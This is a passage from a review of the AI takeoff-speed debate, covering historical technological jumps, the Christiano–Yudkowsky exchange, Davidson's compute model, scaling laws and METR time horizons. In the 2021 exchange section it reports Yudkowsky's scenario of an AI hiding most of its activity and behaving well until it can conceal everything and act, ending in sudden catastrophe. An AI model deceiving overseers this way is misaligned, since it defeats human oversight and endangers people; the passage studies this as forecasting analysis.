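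A reader replied that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with the power of only about 10 tons of TNT. This is a good objection to the claim about critical mass. But the Davy Crockett's warhead was light enough for soldiers to carry and still hundreds of times as powerful as its weight in TNT, so even a first bomb that weak would have been thousands of years ahead of the trend.

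The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but Grace doubts that the spending explains the size of the jump. A country that had spent a little on the problem every year for centuries would still have gone from having no nuclear weapons to having very powerful ones, so the money mainly affected when the jump happened.

The jump from conventional to nuclear explosives disappears if one measures explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. In 1946 an additional nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development and factories. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, takes this as some support for the idea that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because they have already searched hard for small improvements. However, armies must also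 pay to deliver explosives. One plane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the same power in ordinary bombs needed a fleet and its crews, so destruction per dollar might well have jumped too.

### Gradual progress behind a threshold

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, although aeroplanes had been improving since 1903. The Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. A plane could not set the record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record rose all at once to reflect sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes.

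Missiles had to pass a similar threshold, and in their case it also set a minimum speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be fast to go far. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at speed *v* and at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance

R = v²/g

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles (2,575 kilometres), it must leave the ground at about 5 kilometres a second. Its speed over the ground is then about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft in the group's table of earlier crossings averaged 288 knots. Engineers could have improved their rockets by 1 percent a month, and the record would still have risen about 24-fold on the day one of them first had the range.

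Grace points out that someone who followed rockets as well as aircraft could have predicted this, though the record alone gave no warning. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and simple physics gave the speed a rocket would need to cross the ocean.

### New physics and unusual projects

Like nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors depended on a surprise in basic science. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record temperature then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists thought a theory from 1957 ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, and a year later a related material worked at over 90. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about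 fourteen times as fast as before.

Several other jumps had more to do with demand than with new technical ability. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high, but the shell carried little explosive and the gun could hit only a target as large as a city. Grace suggests that engineers might have been able to build such a gun for some time before the German army wanted one to frighten Parisians.

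The *Great Eastern* was even more clearly one man's project. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship, which weighed about five times as much as any before it. Its holds were never full, it lost money for years, and its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables, including the second transatlantic one.

The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends on the calculation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts it at about 400 years if ships had been growing exponentially. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who checked the case independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, put it at 41 years, but he measured the time until the industry built a longer passenger ship, in 1899. If ships had been growing hyperbolically, as the Royal Navy's records suggest, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

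A hyperbolic trend makes large jumps almost impossible by definition. The curve for ships reached infinity in the late 1860s, about a decade after the *Great Eastern*'s launch, so Brunel could have built a ship a thousand times as heavy and been only about a decade ahead of the trend. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that doubling times in computing have also been shrinking. Someone who expects this to continue will count fewer and smaller jumps in computing than someone who expects steady exponential growth, even if they agree on the data.

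### Famous inventions that caused no clear jump

Many inventions with a revolutionary reputation did not cause a robust jump on the measures that the group checked.

- **The printing press.** The number of books produced in Western Europe was above trend afterwards, but it had been about as far above trend in other centuries. The press had a clearer effect on the rate of growth, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.
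- **Eli Whitney's cotton gin.** It was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead in the cotton a person could clean in a day, but the data are poor. American cotton production was growing just as fast before it.
- **Penicillin.** Deaths from syphilis in the United States began their steepest fall slightly before penicillin was in wide use. It was much less unpleasant than the previous drug, but does not seem to have been much more effective.

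Particle accelerators and telecommunications also progressed smoothly, as did the two AI trends that the group examined, chess and image recognition.

Researchers who were not looking for jumps have found even fewer. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected historical costs for 53 technologies and forecast later costs from various past dates, using only the data available at each date. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by the technology's usual amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. They found that trends sometimes break, but not by so much or so often that forecasting becomes useless. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), Magee, Basnet and colleagues likewise found that exponential curves fitted all 28 areas of technology they studied.

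These studies are good evidence that costs and performance usually improve steadily, but steady improvement can eventually add up to as much as a sudden jump. The inflation-adjusted price of solar panels per watt fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. In 1945, nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram by about the same factor in one step.

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, write that no known results show statistically reliable jumps in performance. They think that apparent jumps may be gaps in the data, since a fast-improving technology can change a lot between two recorded points. That is a fair criticism of the cotton gin data, but missing data cannot explain the jump from nuclear weapons, because AI Impacts checked that no explosive before 1945 was better than the one it used for comparison.

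### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so its 32 percent figure does not measure how often ordinary technologies jump. Sempere later tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which includes candle making, roller coasters and aviation. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

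Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 technologies in 50, or 8 percent. The first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology's start if that was later. He therefore estimated that technologies that do jump have about a 1 percent chance of jumping each year, and that an arbitrary technology has about a 0.1 percent chance.

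This sample is much fairer than AI Impacts', but Sempere's judgements are less careful. He counted any kind of improvement, without always choosing a measure or collecting figures. One of his 12 big jumps is the type of transistor now used in computer chips, yet the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at about the same rate before and after that transistor was invented in 1959. He also gives little evidence for his guess that closer study would confirm a third of the jumps. At most, the review suggests that large jumps are probably a good deal rarer than 32 percent, but not so rare that a forecaster can ignore them.

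### Does the base rate favour gradual AI?

The takeoff debate concerns a jump around the arrival of human-level AI, and most of a technology's history falls outside that period. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a large jump in a given decade is about 1 percent. Sempere thought AI was more likely to jump than most technologies. He estimated a 30 percent chance that it would have a large robust jump at some point and, if it is the kind of technology that jumps, a chance of about 2 percent a year. Together, these estimates give a chance of only about 5 or 6 percent in a given decade. He based the adjustment for AI on his experience as a forecaster and expected that more thought might change it substantially.

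AI Impacts also found more jumps in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to a product's main purpose, such as the cotton a person can clean in a day. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend. The other measures averaged only 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. Only six trends were closer to a product's main purpose, but the difference fits Grace's suggestion that people leave fewer easy gains untouched where they are trying hardest. AI companies are trying very hard to improve general ability, so a jump in that should be less likely than a jump on a narrow test.

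Google DeepMind uses the investigation in this way in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper assumes that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. It argues that thousands of researchers divide a large problem into many parts. If the parts depend on each other, the others still limit progress after a breakthrough in one. If one part can substitute for another, lucky and unlucky results tend to average out. The paper allows for exceptions, such as a completely new approach to building AI.

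But DeepMind does not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI systems took over research, research effort could rise sharply, and their abilities would improve very quickly while staying on trend for the effort spent. Someone can therefore accept the base rate for jumps and still expect takeoff to last only months.

Thresholds are a better reason to expect an exception than the fact that some technologies have jumped. An AI system that can do most steps of a research project still needs a person for the rest, so the amount of research that AI completes alone could stay near zero for years and then rise abruptly. As with transatlantic flight, this would be a jump on one measure after gradual progress on others. Whether the jump mattered would depend on how much the last few human steps had been slowing the work.

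It is also easy to defend a claim of continuity after the event by choosing a measure that supports it. The first transatlantic telegraph was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Anyone who predicts that AI will progress smoothly has to name the measure in advance, or almost any outcome will fit the prediction.

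The size of a jump also doesn't show how much it mattered. The *Great Eastern* had little effect on other ships. The printing press transformed Europe without a robust jump on any measure that AI Impacts checked. So if AI progressed without a jump, that would be weak evidence that its effects will be mild or slow.

Changes in the rate of progress may matter more than jumps to anyone worried about speed. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She had not checked this carefully, but if the pattern is real, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. The pyramids are an exception, because the record height rose from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

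## The case for a fast but continuous takeoff, 2018–2023

If large jumps are rare, AI will probably pass through every stage between its present abilities and superintelligence, but it could still do so within a few years. Paul Christiano expected something like this, and argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that an AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would already transform the world, so the economy would be growing extremely fast before anyone built a superintelligence.

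### A test based on world output

Christiano proposed a test that people could check against economic statistics. By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one.

| Time for world output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 19 years (the actual figure for 2000–2019) | 3.7% |
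| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at about five times the recent rate, and later a year in which the economy doubles.

Even hyperbolic growth can pass the test. Under the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, each doubling takes 1/2^(p−1) as long as the one before. The curve passes if this fraction is at least a quarter, which allows any exponent up to 3. Kremer's exponent was 2 and Roodman's about 1.55, so output could follow either curve towards infinity and the takeoff would still count as slow.

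### Why weaker AI should come first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He also argues that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would affect growth and military strength almost as much.

Christiano's argument relied on competition for profit. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, somebody else could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Likewise, a country about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI would probably face a rival that had already gained a large one. The first superintelligence would then appear in a world full of powerful AI systems, and its owners would have less of a lead.

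Few people dispute the first step. The second is harder to defend, because a technology that falls slightly short can be useless for a task. For example, an aeroplane that can fly only nine tenths of the way across the Atlantic is no use for crossing it. Christiano thought the history of technology mostly supported his view, and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

### Arguments for a sudden jump

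AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), published a day before Christiano's essay, reviews eleven reasons AI might be another exception. Both pieces reject the comparison with human evolution because evolution had not been selecting for technological ability.

Intelligence might instead depend on one simple idea that nobody has had yet. Some people think it possible, for instance, that the mental moves needed to play Go are nearly all that a wide range of thinking requires. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. Christiano added that successful AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. Or researchers might already have had the idea and lacked only the hardware, in which case progress would more likely be gradual. Later events fit this last possibility best,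 since much of AI's progress has come from making transformers larger, though a further idea might still be missing.

Another argument for a sudden takeoff is that AI might cross a threshold of generality. An AI below the threshold would eventually stop improving, while one above it could learn anything given enough time. Christiano replied that if generality is so useful, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. The first general systems would then be weak, and AI would cross the threshold long before it could transform the world. Yudkowsky later called this "very plausibly true" but pointed out that it does not show how long the weak stage would last once somebody gave the system a hundred times as much computing power.

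There may also be thresholds in what people can do with a technology, as when a slightly better boat is the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts replied with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. If existing guns fire at 100 metres a second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. The price then rises along with the usefulness, so value for money hardly jumps. The argument holds only if manufacturers know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. AI Impacts called the argument theoretical and did not know how well the evidence supported it.

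Spare hardware could matter because finding a good AI design probably takes far more computing power than training it, and training takes far more than running it. A developer who succeeded could therefore run a huge number of copies at once. AI Impacts compared this to a new audio player, which people can install on millions of computers overnight, but which only replaces a slightly worse player on each. Copying can therefore make an existing jump larger, but it can't create one. Also, if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would probably have bought it already. This argument was weaker in 2018, when they were spending a small fraction of what they spend now.

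The remaining arguments drew shorter answers.

| Reason to expect a jump | Answer |
|---|---|
| An AI that matches people at their worst-automated skill will far exceed them at others | People can use machines for the other skills earlier, as drivers use satellite navigation. This does not work for every skill, since a driver cannot borrow a computer's reaction speed |
| A new technology can start at a high level, as the first aeroplane had a 40-foot wingspan | Features that start high are rarely important. If they were, some broader measure would already exist and would jump too |
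| AI becomes far more valuable once it is slightly better than people | People differ widely in skill, and AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks |
| Output leaps when the last human leaves a process | By then people will be making only a modest difference to output (Christiano's answer) |
| AI that improves itself creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world. Weak self-improvement will also come before strong self-improvement |

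AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing, though it called the matter an open question. It therefore relied on the base rate for all technologies, which it described as extremely low. At the time it had confirmed only about five large jumps. Its later investigation found more than Katja Grace had expected, so the base rate was less reassuring than it had seemed.

### The exchange of September 2021

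Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had spent several hours criticising it section by section. His general complaint was that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, so he only had to find possible flaws in each argument against it. Yudkowsky's point was that an essay that treated sudden takeoff as the default could have done the same to the arguments for smooth progress.

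Yudkowsky also rejected the test. He expected the economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. One reason he expected no faster growth was regulation. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. A company whose AI was about to end the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would not approve it for another few years.

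Deception could also make an AI's behaviour change abruptly after a small gain in ability. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well until it could hide everything, and then to act.

Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He considered it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve. The argument about regulation is a good reason not to rely on world output as a warning sign, but it does not give a reason to expect a jump in AI's abilities themselves.

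Yudkowsky did expect such jumps, because a small change in a design can cause a large change in what it does. He said that no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas had appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. For self-improvement, he again used the example of a nuclear reactor, where a multiplication factor of 0.999 leads to a very different outcome from a factor of 1.001.

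With a multiplication factor of 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to fewer than one after 7,000 generations, while with a factor of 1.001 they grow to about 1.1 million. Neutrons can go through that many generations in less than a second, but if each round of AI improvement took a month, 7,000 rounds would take almost six centuries. Crossing the threshold of 1 therefore leads to a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are very short or the factor quickly rises well above 1.

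Christiano thought people and AI would improve AI together for some time. At some point, AI would make the whole research effort twice as productive, and it might double productivity again six months later and again three months after that. He argued that if AI's contribution grew steadily from a small start, it would overtake that of human researchers while it was still doubling about once a year. He questioned why this should happen only once AI's abilities were doubling every ten seconds.

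Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. Christiano suggested Elo ratings, revenue, or the falling amount of computing power needed for a given task. Christiano's argument is persuasive if AI can do part of the research before it can do all of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* finds this likely, because interns in some laboratories seem to do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the rest.

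Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether competition would make sudden jumps rarer. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's sudden success to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers, and he put the jump at only a few years of progress. He expected fewer such jumps once companies were spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on AI. Yudkowsky answered that big advances often come from an unusual project at the edge of a large field, as with the Wright brothers, whose work was a tiny part of all spending on transport. He argued that even if a trillion dollars went into AI, the decisive prototype could come from a neglected approach.

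Yudkowsky did not claim that this had to happen, and Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could not take credit for predicting the results if his view allowed almost anything. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would earn modest revenue at first, perhaps doubling every year after that. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap and spread widely among programmers within two. His forecast could still be true, but this makes it hard to test before the end.

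Christiano's confidence in competition led him to at least one bad prediction. He estimated that Nvidia charged about ten times what its AI chips cost to make and expected rivals to erode its lead. Instead, demand for those chips made Nvidia the world's most valuable company.

### Christiano's own odds

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, at about one third. In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised it to 40–50 percent, but nearly all of the increase came from scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He put less than 10 percent on the more extreme scenarios.

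He illustrated the boundary with an economy in which AI and people can do exactly the same work, so total output is the sum of what each produces. In the table, human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
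| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. The economy then doubles again in a single year, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

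Even in the slow case, growth is only 7 percent two years before the one-year doubling begins. Christiano thought the real world would probably be slower than this model, mainly because people and AI can produce more together than separately. He guessed that AI's revenue was growing two- to fourfold a year, a range that spans the boundary.

### The Olympiad forecasts

After the chat, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement they could settle sooner. This was difficult because Yudkowsky mostly expected the same steady progress as Christiano until shortly before the end. In November 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each.

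In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the single hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or higher. They were competing for credibility rather than money, although people often call this a bet.

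Christiano conceded after OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced results at gold-medal level in July 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Each company's system solved the same five problems, missing only the hardest, and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the score needed for gold.

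By the usual rule for scoring forecasts, the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, the ratio of their forecasts (16 percent to 8). Someone who had trusted both men equally on this question would now trust him twice as much as the other. But both had thought gold unlikely, and one commenter in 2022 believed that most deep learning researchers would have given it a higher chance than either did.

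Christiano had written in advance that an AI winning a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. In the same post he explained why a medal could settle little about whether progress would be continuous. His theory was about crowded and profitable fields, but companies had invested little in automated theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

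AI's progress towards a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad does not look much like a jump either. Simon Willison recounts that Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level in 2024 by solving four of the six problems, using specialised systems that took up to three days on some of them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems AI solved in 2025 were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. Progress was faster than Christiano had expected, but it came in steps. Even so, the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at only 45 percent at one point after the silver-medal result.

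### Davidson's compute-centred model

Christiano had argued that takeoff would be continuous but had no detailed model of how long it would last. Tom Davidson built one in a report that Open Philanthropy published in 2023. His model measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could do all of them. This measure depends on what AI could do, so slow regulators would not affect it directly. It ends at roughly human-level AI, where most writers say takeoff begins. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

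The main quantity in the model is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A developer who doubles the hardware and also finds a method that needs half as much computing has four times the effective compute. Davidson estimated takeoff in two stages:

1. He estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks than one that could do 20 percent. His best guess was about 10,000 times as much.
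2. He simulated how quickly developers would cover that gap through more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks in the economy and in research, it speeds up all three.

His median was three years. The table gives his probabilities from *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. He gave separate figures for the time from AI that could do 20 percent of AI research to AI that could do all of it.

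| Length of takeoff | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Takeoff is shorter in the first column because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work. By the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it would already be doing more than 20 percent of AI research and speeding up its own development.

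The median does not depend on AI dramatically speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind researchers estimated in 2026 that effective compute was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, developers would cover a 10,000-fold gap in four years without any such speedup. But much of that growth comes from spending, which cannot keep rising 2.5-fold a year indefinitely. If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips (1.5-fold a year) and better algorithms (threefold) would together raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year, and covering the gap would take a little over six years.

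The size of the gap is one of the weakest parts of the model, because nobody has trained an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and it is hard even to say when an AI could do 20 percent of them. At tenfold growth a year, a 100-fold gap would take two years to cross and a millionfold gap would take six. Davidson also had to guess how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of it, and how quickly better algorithms would become harder to find. These two questions are the main focus of later models. He called his estimate for takeoffs of under three months especially unreliable.

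The model also assumes that enough effective compute will eventually produce an AI that can do every cognitive task, so it cannot show that takeoff will be continuous. Developers could close the whole 10,000-fold gap in effective compute and still not reach human-level AI if it requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

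## Smooth trends and surprising abilities in deep learning, 2012–2026

Davidson's model assumes that AI improves steadily as developers add computing power and find better algorithms. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, has produced a long record since 2012 for checking this assumption. Its best-known successes surprised most people, including many AI researchers, but a surprising result can still be close to a trend that few people were following.

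### AlexNet and AlphaGo

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 kinds of object each photograph showed. The winner was wrong on 28.2 percent of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network trained for about six days on two graphics cards. It was wrong on 15.3 percent, while the runner-up, which used older methods, was wrong on 26.2 percent.

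Errors had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, so a fall of 10.5 points equaled about 4.4 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a jump of about three and a half years, or about five if one expects errors to shrink by a constant percentage each year. AI Impacts tried several versions of this calculation, and none put AlexNet ten years ahead of the trend. But the trend is based on only two earlier contests, so nobody can be very confident about what it was.

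The pace of improvement changed more clearly. The winning error rate fell by about 8 percent of its value in the year before AlexNet and by about 38 percent a year in the three years after it, reaching 3.6 percent in 2015, as nearly everyone switched to neural networks.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, looks more like a jump. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Go programs were gaining about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. In March 2016, roughly eight years ahead of that estimate, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

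Hardware accounted for some of those eight years. On a single graphics processor, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of about 2,180, compared with about 1,930 for Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs. Eight processors raised AlphaGo's rating to 2,890, and 176 raised it to 3,140. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that the break with the trend looks much smaller after allowing for the hardware and the size of DeepMind's team. This fits Christiano's explanation that a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. However, hardware did not account for all of the improvement. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, running on four of Google's newer AI chips, won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee with 48 older ones.

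### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls with the computing power used in training according to a simple formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

*L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. In 2022 a DeepMind team added a term to the formula for the minimum loss that no amount of compute can remove. The team also showed that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used.

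Developers can use these curves to forecast the loss of a larger model. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute. But the formula does not give the loss at which a model will gain the abilities people want from it, such as adding, writing a working program or doing research.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

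In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. They listed dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), when scores rose sharply. If abilities emerge this way as AI develops, a developer could train a slightly larger model and find that it has a dangerous new skill.

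Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rises came mostly from how the tests were scored. A test of addition usually gives no credit unless every digit is right. When the researchers counted how many digits were wrong instead, the same models' scores improved gradually with size. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also made abilities "emerge" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

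The same thing happens in any long task where every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of 50 steps succeeds with probability *p*^50.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed without error half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

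Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right to succeed. Raising its accuracy on each step from 80 to 90 percent halves the number of mistakes, but someone who checks only finished tasks almost always sees failure at both levels. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent lifts the success rate from 0.5 to 60 percent, so the ability seems to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that steady improvement often lies behind a sudden rise. Wei replied that people who ask for a sum want the right answer, and one wrong digit makes it useless to them. This is a good point about consequences, since a 50-step task might be a cyberattack that does no harm until the last step works. Only someone who tracked the smooth score and knew what level would be enough would have advance warning.

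Work since 2025 has complicated both positions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, leaving them only to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering largely did. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points. Only some runs learned a given skill, and the share that did rose gradually with network size. A developer who trains only one model at each size may therefore see a jump that depends partly on luck.

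Calling progress smooth or sudden also raises a more basic problem. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) points out that no known scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. The same rise in a test score could reflect a small gain in ability at one point on the scale and a large gain at another, so a straight line on a graph of scores is weaker evidence of steady progress than it appears.

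### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures ability by how long a task takes a person. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the reason given for this choice is that AI agents often have the skill for each single step but struggle to string many steps together. The method has four parts:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an estimate.
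2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes much faster. An AI with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because the testers come to each task without background knowledge. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

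The results do not fit the simple model of independent steps. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 50 percent horizon would be about three times the 80 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50 percent horizon was about 14 hours and the 80 percent horizon about one hour, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Tasks of the same length evidently vary widely in difficulty for AI. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

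METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same doubling time for the whole period but shorter ones for recent years.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
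| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the change came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. This made the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper.

### Why the measure is reaching its limits

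METR can't find where an agent starts to fail without tasks that the agent fails. The new set contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. After correcting a modelling mistake, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

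Even so, progress was faster than Ajeya Cotra, who follows it closely, had expected. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this guess was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Two reanalyses reach different conclusions about the trend's significance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may have required little improvement. This cannot explain the later growth, from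 about one hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours a year later.

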